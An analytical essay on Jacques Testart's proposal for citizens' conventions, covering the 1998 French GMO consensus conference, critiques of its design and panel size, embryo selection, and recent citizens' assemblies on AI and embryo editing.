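Observers summed up the panel's report as "yes, but". The panel asked for a ban on marker genes that confer antibiotic resistance, monitoring of GM crops, and more research on ecological risks before large-scale planting. It wanted seed companies to pay for environmental damage out of their own funds. It also wanted the commission that assessed GMOs to have two colleges, one scientific and one general, and to publish minority opinions. Finally, it called for a United Nations advisory commission that governments would have to consult before authorising a GMO.

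Testart and colleagues include a moratorium in their selection from the report, but Joly and colleagues say that the panel discussed a total moratorium several times and could not agree on it.

Few of these ideas were new, and according to Joly and colleagues, the panel's main contribution was to make them respectable. Many people in farming and industry had opposed labelling, and the conference helped overcome their resistance and start a project for GMO-free supply chains. Specialists had already proposed reforming expert committees, but others had dismissed this as "anti-science" until a group of ordinary people asked for it. The most original proposal was to make seed companies liable, an idea absent until then from both the political agenda and the public debate.

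Testart and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the authorities had adopted some of the recommendations, but did not say which. The clearest match is the division into two colleges. A new High Council for Biotechnology replaced the old commission in 2008, according to the Assemblée nationale's papers on the bill. It had one scientific committee and another for economic, ethical and social questions, according to a later hearing at the Assemblée.

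The council was created ten years after the 1998 process, and the deputies who examined the bill drew on the *Grenelle de l'environnement*, a national round of environmental negotiations in 2007. Senator Gérard Longuet therefore made the connection too direct when he said that the 1998 process had led to the council's creation, at a public hearing recorded in OPECST's *Les nouvelles techniques de sélection végétale en 2021* (2021). Several members of the council resigned, and the government abolished it at the end of 2021, moving risk assessment to the food-safety agency Anses.

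In the short term, the government responded not to the panel itself but to Le Déaut's report, which gave the panel's recommendations a large place. Some official bodies received less. Joly and colleagues note that the government gave no official response to a 1999 report on GMOs from the Economic and Social Council. In 2001 the French food-safety agency found traces of GMOs in ordinary maize seed, and the European commissioner for health said that people would have to live with it. The panel had accepted GMOs only if consumers had a real choice. Joly and colleagues believe that the government's failure to act on such conditions helped harden the conflict.

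### The panellist who left

The organisers had chosen fifteen people, but only fourteen signed the report. According to Le Meur, the other left after hearing that her DNA was the same as that of plants and animals. She said that she wanted no GMOs and did not want to keep listening to things that shocked her. Nobody talked about her departure, he writes. He thinks she raised the most important question, which is who has the right to give an opinion.

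Joly and colleagues had discussed her case fifteen years earlier, though they too remarked that accounts of the conference generally omit it. In their version, she left when she understood that scientists were moving genes between species and even between kingdoms of life. She turned out to be too involved in the subject to continue, although the organisers had chosen her because she seemed to have no involvement in it.

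Joly and colleagues admit that the method is biased, since only people willing to debate a technology can take part, which excludes some of its most radical opponents. This matters for Testart's fourth premise because the woman had no financial interest and no lobby had approached her. Her objection was moral, and more facts about gene transfer would not necessarily have changed it. A convention could reduce the problem by letting a panellist who withdraws add a statement to the final opinion. Testart's published reply to Le Meur does not mention the woman.

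### Le Meur's other objections

Le Meur agrees with Testart about the power of science over society but rejects his remedy. He denies that any training can be neutral, because somebody has to decide what the panel should know and everyone involved may overlook the same thing. His example is Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who would have dismissed the idea that genetic information could flow from proteins back to RNA because it contradicted the "central dogma" of biology.

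Testart replied that everybody knows science is not neutral, and that this is why people with opposing views must agree on the programme. "Whoever knows better can tell us," he added. Requiring this agreement is a good answer to the charge of bias towards one side. It does not help with ideas that no side has thought of, but an expert committee or a parliament would miss those too.

Le Meur's second objection is that citizens must become minor experts before anyone will listen to them. He points out that people have the right to vote even though few of them read every party's programme before an election. He rejects rule by experts even when they share his opposition to GMOs. Testart answered that the trainers also come from the social sciences and civil society. He said he wants to build a group that can find good solutions, not to ask each person when they know enough to have an opinion.

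The 1998 panel's experience supports Testart here. The facilitator thought the members would have become "little experts" if they had tried to give expert advice, and that they avoided this by judging the debate as citizens. But Le Meur is also making a point about rights, and a panel's good behaviour cannot answer it. If Parliament gives fifteen trained people a special hearing, everyone else has a little less influence. Testart accepts this because he thinks informed advice serves everyone better.

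Finally, Le Meur suspects that a convention held after an innovation has appeared can only help people to accept it. He noticed that Sciences Citoyennes, whose members he describes as almost all scientists, hoped conventions would restore trust in science. Testart agreed that conventions should come early. The 1998 conference took place after a GM maize had been approved, and its panel mostly set conditions for a technology it took as given. But Testart also wants the arguments about a subject to have circulated in public before a convention begins, and the public often starts arguing only when a product is close to the market. He would have to find subjects in the fairly short period between the start of public debate and the product's arrival on the market.

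Le Meur proposes a more ambitious alternative. Citizens would decide for themselves when they know enough, and their opinions would be binding. But he thinks this could work only in a much smaller society than France.

### Panel size

Fifteen people are a poor sample of a country. If organisers draw *n* people at random, the chance that the panel includes nobody from a group making up a share *p* of the population is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 10% of the population and a panel of 15, this is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. The usual 95% margin of error, for an opinion that half the population holds, is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*).

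| People drawn | Sampling margin | Chance that a group forming 10% of the population is absent | Chance that a view held by 60% of the population is in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 25 points | 21% | 21% |
| 150 | about 8 points | almost zero | about 0.5% |
| 1,000 | about 3 points | almost zero | almost zero |

Testart has claimed that panels of 15 and 150 people are "the same thing" compared with a population of tens of millions. This is statistically wrong, because the margin of error depends on the size of the panel and hardly at all on the size of the country. He is right that neither panel would replace a national vote, but a clear national majority is much less likely to end up as a minority on a panel of 150 than on one of 15.

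Testart mostly rejects the comparison between a citizens' panel and a statistical sample. He thinks people who want a larger panel imagine a miniature referendum and forget that the members learn about the subject. He told Le Meur that 15 to 20 fully informed people can say more about the common good than 60 million, of whom fewer than one in a thousand have examined the problem. A panel needs someone to raise each important argument, but a second person raising it adds little. Members of a large group also have less time to answer one another, and he thinks humanitude is less likely to appear.

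This works if the panel hears the arguments from sources other than its own members. In a convention it does, because the steering committee has to include the opposing positions in the training. The panel's composition still affects how its members weigh what they hear. A night-shift worker or a parent of a disabled child may notice a consequence that none of the trainers mentioned. But a group that makes up 5% of the population would be missing from 46% of randomly drawn panels of 15.

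Organisers can correct part of this with stratified selection, reserving places by sex, age, occupation or region. A group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about twenty names in an initial draw of 200, so the organisers can nearly always give it a seat. But fifteen seats cannot cover every combination of characteristics, since two sexes, three age bands and five types of occupation already make thirty. Quotas also guarantee representation only for the characteristics that organisers record.

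Testart wants panels to be as diverse as possible, rather than to match the proportions of each group in the population. Two of the 1998 panellists were farmers, a far higher proportion than in the population. That makes sense because farmers' experience is useful in a discussion of GM crops.

### Evidence from other panels

The 1998 study shows that one group handled a difficult subject well. It had no comparison group, and its authors used the videos and observers to infer what the panellists had learned. Joly and colleagues also report less encouraging research on a 1994 British conference on plant biotechnology. The researcher Les Levidow asked whether that conference had democratised technology or "technologised" democracy, and concluded that the format discouraged citizens from exploring different technical options. Joly and colleagues found the same limitation in France, where the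 panel had little time with the experts and was better able to set conditions than to propose other technologies.

In *Expert hearings in mini-publics*, Leino, Kulha, Setälä and colleagues (2022) report an experiment with an online panel in Finland that discussed measures against Covid-19 in March 2021. They varied the order in which participants heard experts from different fields. Neither the experts' field nor the order had a systematic effect on participants' views. This supports Testart's claim that citizens can listen to specialists without simply adopting their outlook. However, the researchers did not test what happens when organisers leave out one side of a controversy, which Testart's steering committee is supposed to prevent.

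*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) reports on a long weekend in which more than 500 registered voters in the United States discussed five national issues. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Among those who took part, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. Discussion therefore changed opinions in a way that the passing of time alone did not. But this does not show that participants became more altruistic, since people can agree on something that harms those outside the room. To test humanitude directly, researchers would have to measure, before and after a convention, how much of their own interest participants will give up, and compare them with similar volunteers who read the same material but never meet.

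## Applying the procedure to AI and human enhancement

Testart worries most about preimplantation diagnosis, a technology he helped make possible. It lets laboratories test the genes of IVF embryos before transferring one to the womb. Testart warned against it before anyone could perform it. He explained his objections to deputies preparing a new bioethics law, in a hearing transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jacques Testart, biologiste* (2018).

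### Testart on embryo selection and transhumanism

Testart compares embryo selection with abortion on medical grounds. A woman whose fetus has a serious disorder can end the pregnancy, but she has no other fetus to choose from, and he told Pratiques that the abortion can cause great suffering. A couple who want one child may have several embryos in a laboratory, and nothing stops them from choosing the best.

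Testart expects the number of embryos per couple to grow. Researchers have made mouse eggs and sperm from ordinary cells, such as skin cells. If this works in humans, a couple could have hundreds of embryos without the hormone treatment and surgery that IVF now requires. In 2018, Testart thought this might be ten years away, and he wanted the ethical debate to start immediately.

Testart proposes limiting genetic tests to one mutation across all of a couple's embryos. He had been asking for this for almost twenty years, and citizens consulted on bioethics in 2009 proposed it too, but Parliament did not adopt it. The rule would leave parents little room to look for the "best" child. It would also force a couple at risk of passing on two serious diseases to choose which one to test for.

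Testart is less worried about editing embryos' genes than about selecting embryos. He told the deputies that the editing tool CRISPR still caused unpredictable changes elsewhere in the genome, and that nobody could accept its use in humans unless the child's safety was certain. He thinks the excitement about editing distracts people from selection, which already works.

The deputy Jean-Louis Touraine objected to the word "eugenics", which covers both forced sterilisation and a test that spares one family a serious disease. He said nobody had used the test to have blond children with blue eyes. Testart agreed that the word is ambiguous and admitted using it partly to provoke. But he thinks parents' free choices would converge, because most people want similar traits in a baby.

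Touraine also asked whether IVF would exist if an ethical debate had come first. Testart replied that vaccination would have passed with some delay, but he was less sure about IVF. Later experiments on mice showed that changing the calcium or potassium around a fertilised egg for a few minutes alters birth weight. He said that his team would not have dared to try IVF if they had known this, and might have waited for the Chinese to be bolder. He still prefers slower science, although the caution he recommends could have prevented his own best-known achievement and the births that followed.

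Testart thinks embryo selection leads towards transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities through technology. He and the journalist Agnès Rousseaux wrote a book against it, *Au péril de l'humain* (2018). He does not count IVF as enhancement, because it makes up for a couple's inability to conceive. Asked at the hearing how to govern such questions, he called citizens' conventions "the ideal tool".

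He also gave the deputies more detail on his idea of running several conventions on the same question. Each would have its own panel, experts and steering committee, and all would meet at the same time so that none could influence the others. Their shared answers would have "almost" the force of law, but would still go through Parliament, whose members would have to justify any opposition. Separate steering committees are an improvement, because one committee's oversights would no longer affect every panel.

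Testart debated Laurent Alexandre, a French doctor and entrepreneur who writes in favour of these technologies. Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018) reports that Testart wanted the United Nations to organise conventions on all major controversies and set legally binding limits.

Testart says almost nothing about AI in these statements. At the hearing he discussed transhumanism but not AI, and in the debate he came closest to the subject when he complained about children addicted to tablets and smartphones. He did not propose a convention on AI on either occasion, although "all major controversies" would presumably include it.

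### Three assemblies on AI and embryo editing

Others have since held citizens' assemblies on both subjects. None of the three described below followed Testart's protocol, but each shares some of its features.

| | Montpellier | French-speaking Switzerland | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in local public services | AI in society | Editing the genes of human embryos |
| Date | November 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 | September 2022 |
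| Members | 40 residents | 40 residents | 21 patients and relatives |
| Length | 30 hours of debate and drafting | Four days | Four days |
| Organiser | The metropolitan authority | A university's AI centre | A genomics education programme |
| People with a stake | Excluded if they worked in AI | No exclusion among the selection criteria | Recruited on purpose |

Montpellier came closest to Testart's rules. Its sponsor had the power to act, and the organisers excluded people with professional ties to AI, according to *2025 Award "Best Practice in Citizen Participation"* (2025), a prize page from OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy. But the members were accompanied by a team of experts instead of a steering committee of opponents. The team's leader was the mathematician and former deputy Cédric Villani, who had written an influential report on France's AI strategy. Métropole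 magazine's *Encadrer le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) announced beforehand that guarantors would watch over the impartiality of the debates. Guarantors can make sure that everyone gets to speak, but opponents are more likely to notice when the programme leaves out an argument.

The Convention citoyenne pour l'Intelligence Artificielle had to say what kind of AI would serve residents and the area, which assumes that some kind would. Its opinion, *Quelle intelligence artificielle au service des habitants et du territoire* (2024), nevertheless sets strict conditions. In climate policy, the authority should use AI only if there is no less damaging alternative without AI and the AI saves more carbon than it emits. Any project using personal data needs an impact study first. Residents must always be able to talk to a member of staff, and a human must take responsibility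 for the final decision.

The members also wanted an ethics committee to examine every important AI project. It would consist of varied, independent experts. Citizens would follow its work, and the authority would publish the committee's advice. Some members also wanted the authority to consult residents directly on sensitive projects. They lost by 20 votes to 13, and the opinion records both positions, as Testart's rules on dissent would require. The result is also awkward for him, because a panel of trained citizens chose to hand later decisions to the kind of body he distrusts.

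Montpellier Méditerranée Métropole (2025) describes its AI strategy as "enriched" by the convention's work. This wording places only a weak obligation on the authority, because residents cannot tell from it which recommendations the authority accepted or why it refused the others. The strategy went to the metropolitan council in October 2024, though the magazine had announced a debate for the first quarter of the year.

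The Swiss assembly provides unusually good figures on who volunteers. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers, based at the federal technology institute in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. Graduates made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the volunteers, while the share of people well to the right politically fell from 11% to 7%. A weighted draw then reduced the share of graduates to 37.5% in the final group and raised that of people well to the right to 8%. The draw could not correct for the 90% who never replied, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged some of them.

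Members chose their own themes, whereas Testart wants a convention to answer one or a few precise questions. Their 20 proposals ranged from a federal AI office to labels for work made by humans. They described their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on the decisions that AI systems can make alone. They also asked for long-term research funding. Nothing suggests that the organisers steered them towards this, but an AI research centre would struggle to prove that it didn't. A steering committee that included critics of AI research would have protected the centre and the members from that suspicion. The assembly had no government sponsor, so no authority had promised to respond to its proposals.

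The British jury reversed Testart's rule on interests. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) describes a jury of people affected by genetic conditions, who considered whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious conditions. Testart would have such people testify or sit on the steering committee, and choose others for the panel. His rule makes sense if the panel is to speak for the general interest, whereas the British design makes sense for finding out what people with genetic conditions want from a technology that is supposed to help them. Because the purposes differ, a government would be wrong to treat one as a substitute for the other.

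### An illustration: choosing embryos by predicted intelligence

Suppose that clinics can give each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts a trait, here intelligence, by adding up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. Suppose also that, before the next revision of the bioethics law, Parliament asks a convention: "Should the law allow couples having IVF to choose between embryos by predicted intelligence and, if so, under what conditions?" The question is narrow enough for the panel to consider over a few weekends, and the panel can answer no.

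The ten members of the steering committee might be:

- the head of a company that sells the scores, and a geneticist who thinks they are too weak to use;
- a fertility doctor who would offer the test, and one who would refuse;
- two transhumanists who disagree with each other;
- a disability campaigner, and a critic of eugenics such as Testart;
- a sociologist who studies inequality, and a specialist in public debate.

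The two transhumanists are there because the movement is divided. *Transhumanisme(s) & droit(s)* (Cayol and Gaillard, 2022) distinguishes a "social" current, which hopes that genetic improvement could correct natural inequalities, from a libertarian one, which holds that enhancement is a private matter that majorities should not decide. The libertarian might refuse to join, since joining could seem to concede the panel's right to judge. The best way to persuade them would be to put that objection in the programme, so that the panel has to consider whether the state should decide at all.

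The organisers would exclude employees of fertility clinics and testing companies, and active members of transhumanist or anti-eugenics groups. Other cases are harder to decide. A woman undergoing IVF has a direct interest, but anyone who hopes to have children also has some interest. The parent of a child with an intellectual disability has no money at stake and might understand the question better than anyone else in the room. Testart's rule against personal involvement would probably exclude both the woman and the parent, but they could appear as witnesses.

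The first dispute would be over how much embryo selection achieves. Suppose the predictions for one couple's embryos are accurate on average and vary with a standard deviation of 2 IQ points. The expected advantage of the top embryo over an average one is 2 × *i*(*n*), where *i*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. With 5 embryos, *i* is about 1.16 and the advantage is 2.3 points. With 100 embryos, *i* is about 2.51 and the advantage is 5 points, so twenty times as many embryos would only slightly more than double the advantage. The company and the sceptical geneticist would argue about the size of the standard deviation, and about whether the same variants also raise the risk of some illness.

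Even with better figures, some panellists may think that five points are worth having if they are safe, and others that no parent should rank children in this way. The panel would also have to decide where treatment stops. Testart told the deputies that if doctors can restore sight to blind people and make it sharper than normal, people with normal sight will ask for the same. Similarly, a panel that allowed tests for severe intellectual disability could find it hard to say why the permission should end there. Testart's own limit would rule out polygenic scores, because they use many variants and he would allow a test for only one mutation.

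A national convention could deal reasonably well with embryo selection, because the treatment takes place in clinics that French law regulates and the choice between embryos will raise the same moral questions a year later. It is less clear that AI is developed in places that French law regulates, or that the moral questions it raises will be the same a year later.

### What AI makes harder

People with no stake in AI are hard to find. In the Swiss survey, 87% of respondents had used an AI tool, and 34% thought it likely that AI would replace or deeply transform their job within five years. Excluding only people who work in AI, as Montpellier did, is probably the most that organisers can do.

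AI products could also undermine the panel's isolation. A panellist who asks a chatbot about a difficult point at home gets a private explanation from a product of the industry under discussion. The Swiss members deliberated without using AI. A convention on AI would need a similar rule that also applied during the weeks between weekend sessions.

Much of the expertise is held by people who work for the companies. Testart's design partly allows for this, since company researchers can join the steering committee and face critics there. But the critics need to know enough to challenge them, and being able to choose witnesses doesn't give a convention access to a company's internal test results. The Montpellier convention recognised this problem and wanted its ethics committee to be able to call in independent auditors. It also wanted the local authority to prefer open-source systems, which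 outsiders can inspect.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* warns that the information needed to diagnose a technical incident could be dangerous to share with an assembly. It recommends leaving such diagnosis to specialists and asking citizens for norms on safety and responsibility. This is close to Testart's division of labour between researchers and citizens. But it leaves the panel relying on specialists for the facts, and many AI specialists work for employers with a lot to lose.

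A French panel also can't bind a developer in California or Shenzhen. It can recommend rules for what companies sell in France and what public bodies buy, and nearly everything the Montpellier convention asked for concerned the authority's own services. Such rules would cover a good deal of everyday AI, but not the decision to build a more powerful system abroad, even though its risks might cross borders. Embryo selection has a milder version of this problem, since Testart noted that French people could already buy genetic tests online that were illegal in France.

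Testart's answer is the United Nations, but its members are governments, and those with leading AI companies would have to consent to any binding limit. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both national governments and the leading AI companies. Independence would protect the assembly from the people it has to judge, but it would also leave the assembly without the sponsor Testart requires, one with the power to turn an opinion into law. On genome editing, Involve, the charity that facilitated the British jury, describes a more gradual route in which national juries feed into a planned global assembly led from the University of Canberra.

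Alexandre raised a related objection in his debate with Testart. He said that governments think fifteen days ahead, while China's government thinks fifty years ahead and the big technology companies a thousand. The figures are rhetorical, but competition is a serious problem for any country that wants to wait. Testart answered that falling behind in a race towards the edge could help a country survive. This is true if the danger is real and the others in the race stop before they cause a disaster that affects everyone.

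AI could also advance considerably while the procedure runs. The deadlines in the constitutional bill from Davi and colleagues add up to 14 months, and Testart allows another nine for the convention itself. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend continues, they will grow roughly fifteenfold in 14 months and more than eightyfold over the full 23 months.

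The delay begins even earlier, because somebody has to agree to hold an assembly. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). It repeated this in its second report, and its vice-chair was still urging the government to act in 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*).

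One possible answer is a permanent body. A 2026 University of Edinburgh report recommends that the UK government create a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. A standing assembly would save the months needed to set up a new one, but its permanent members would become known to lobbyists and might want to keep their seats. Testart has people serve only once for this reason. A permanent office that recruits a new panel for each question would avoid most of these problems. The citizens' participation commission in Davi and colleagues' bill could serve as that office.

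The other answer is to ask about purposes and limits, as *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests for AI and as Testart has long wanted for bioethics. The Montpellier rule that a human must take the final decision applies to any model, whereas an opinion on whether one model is accurate enough to process building permits could be out of date before the council votes. But even a rule like that can become less effective as systems improve, if officials get used to approving whatever the software recommends. The Montpellier members warned of "dependence on AI" and asked that public staff keep the skills to work without it.
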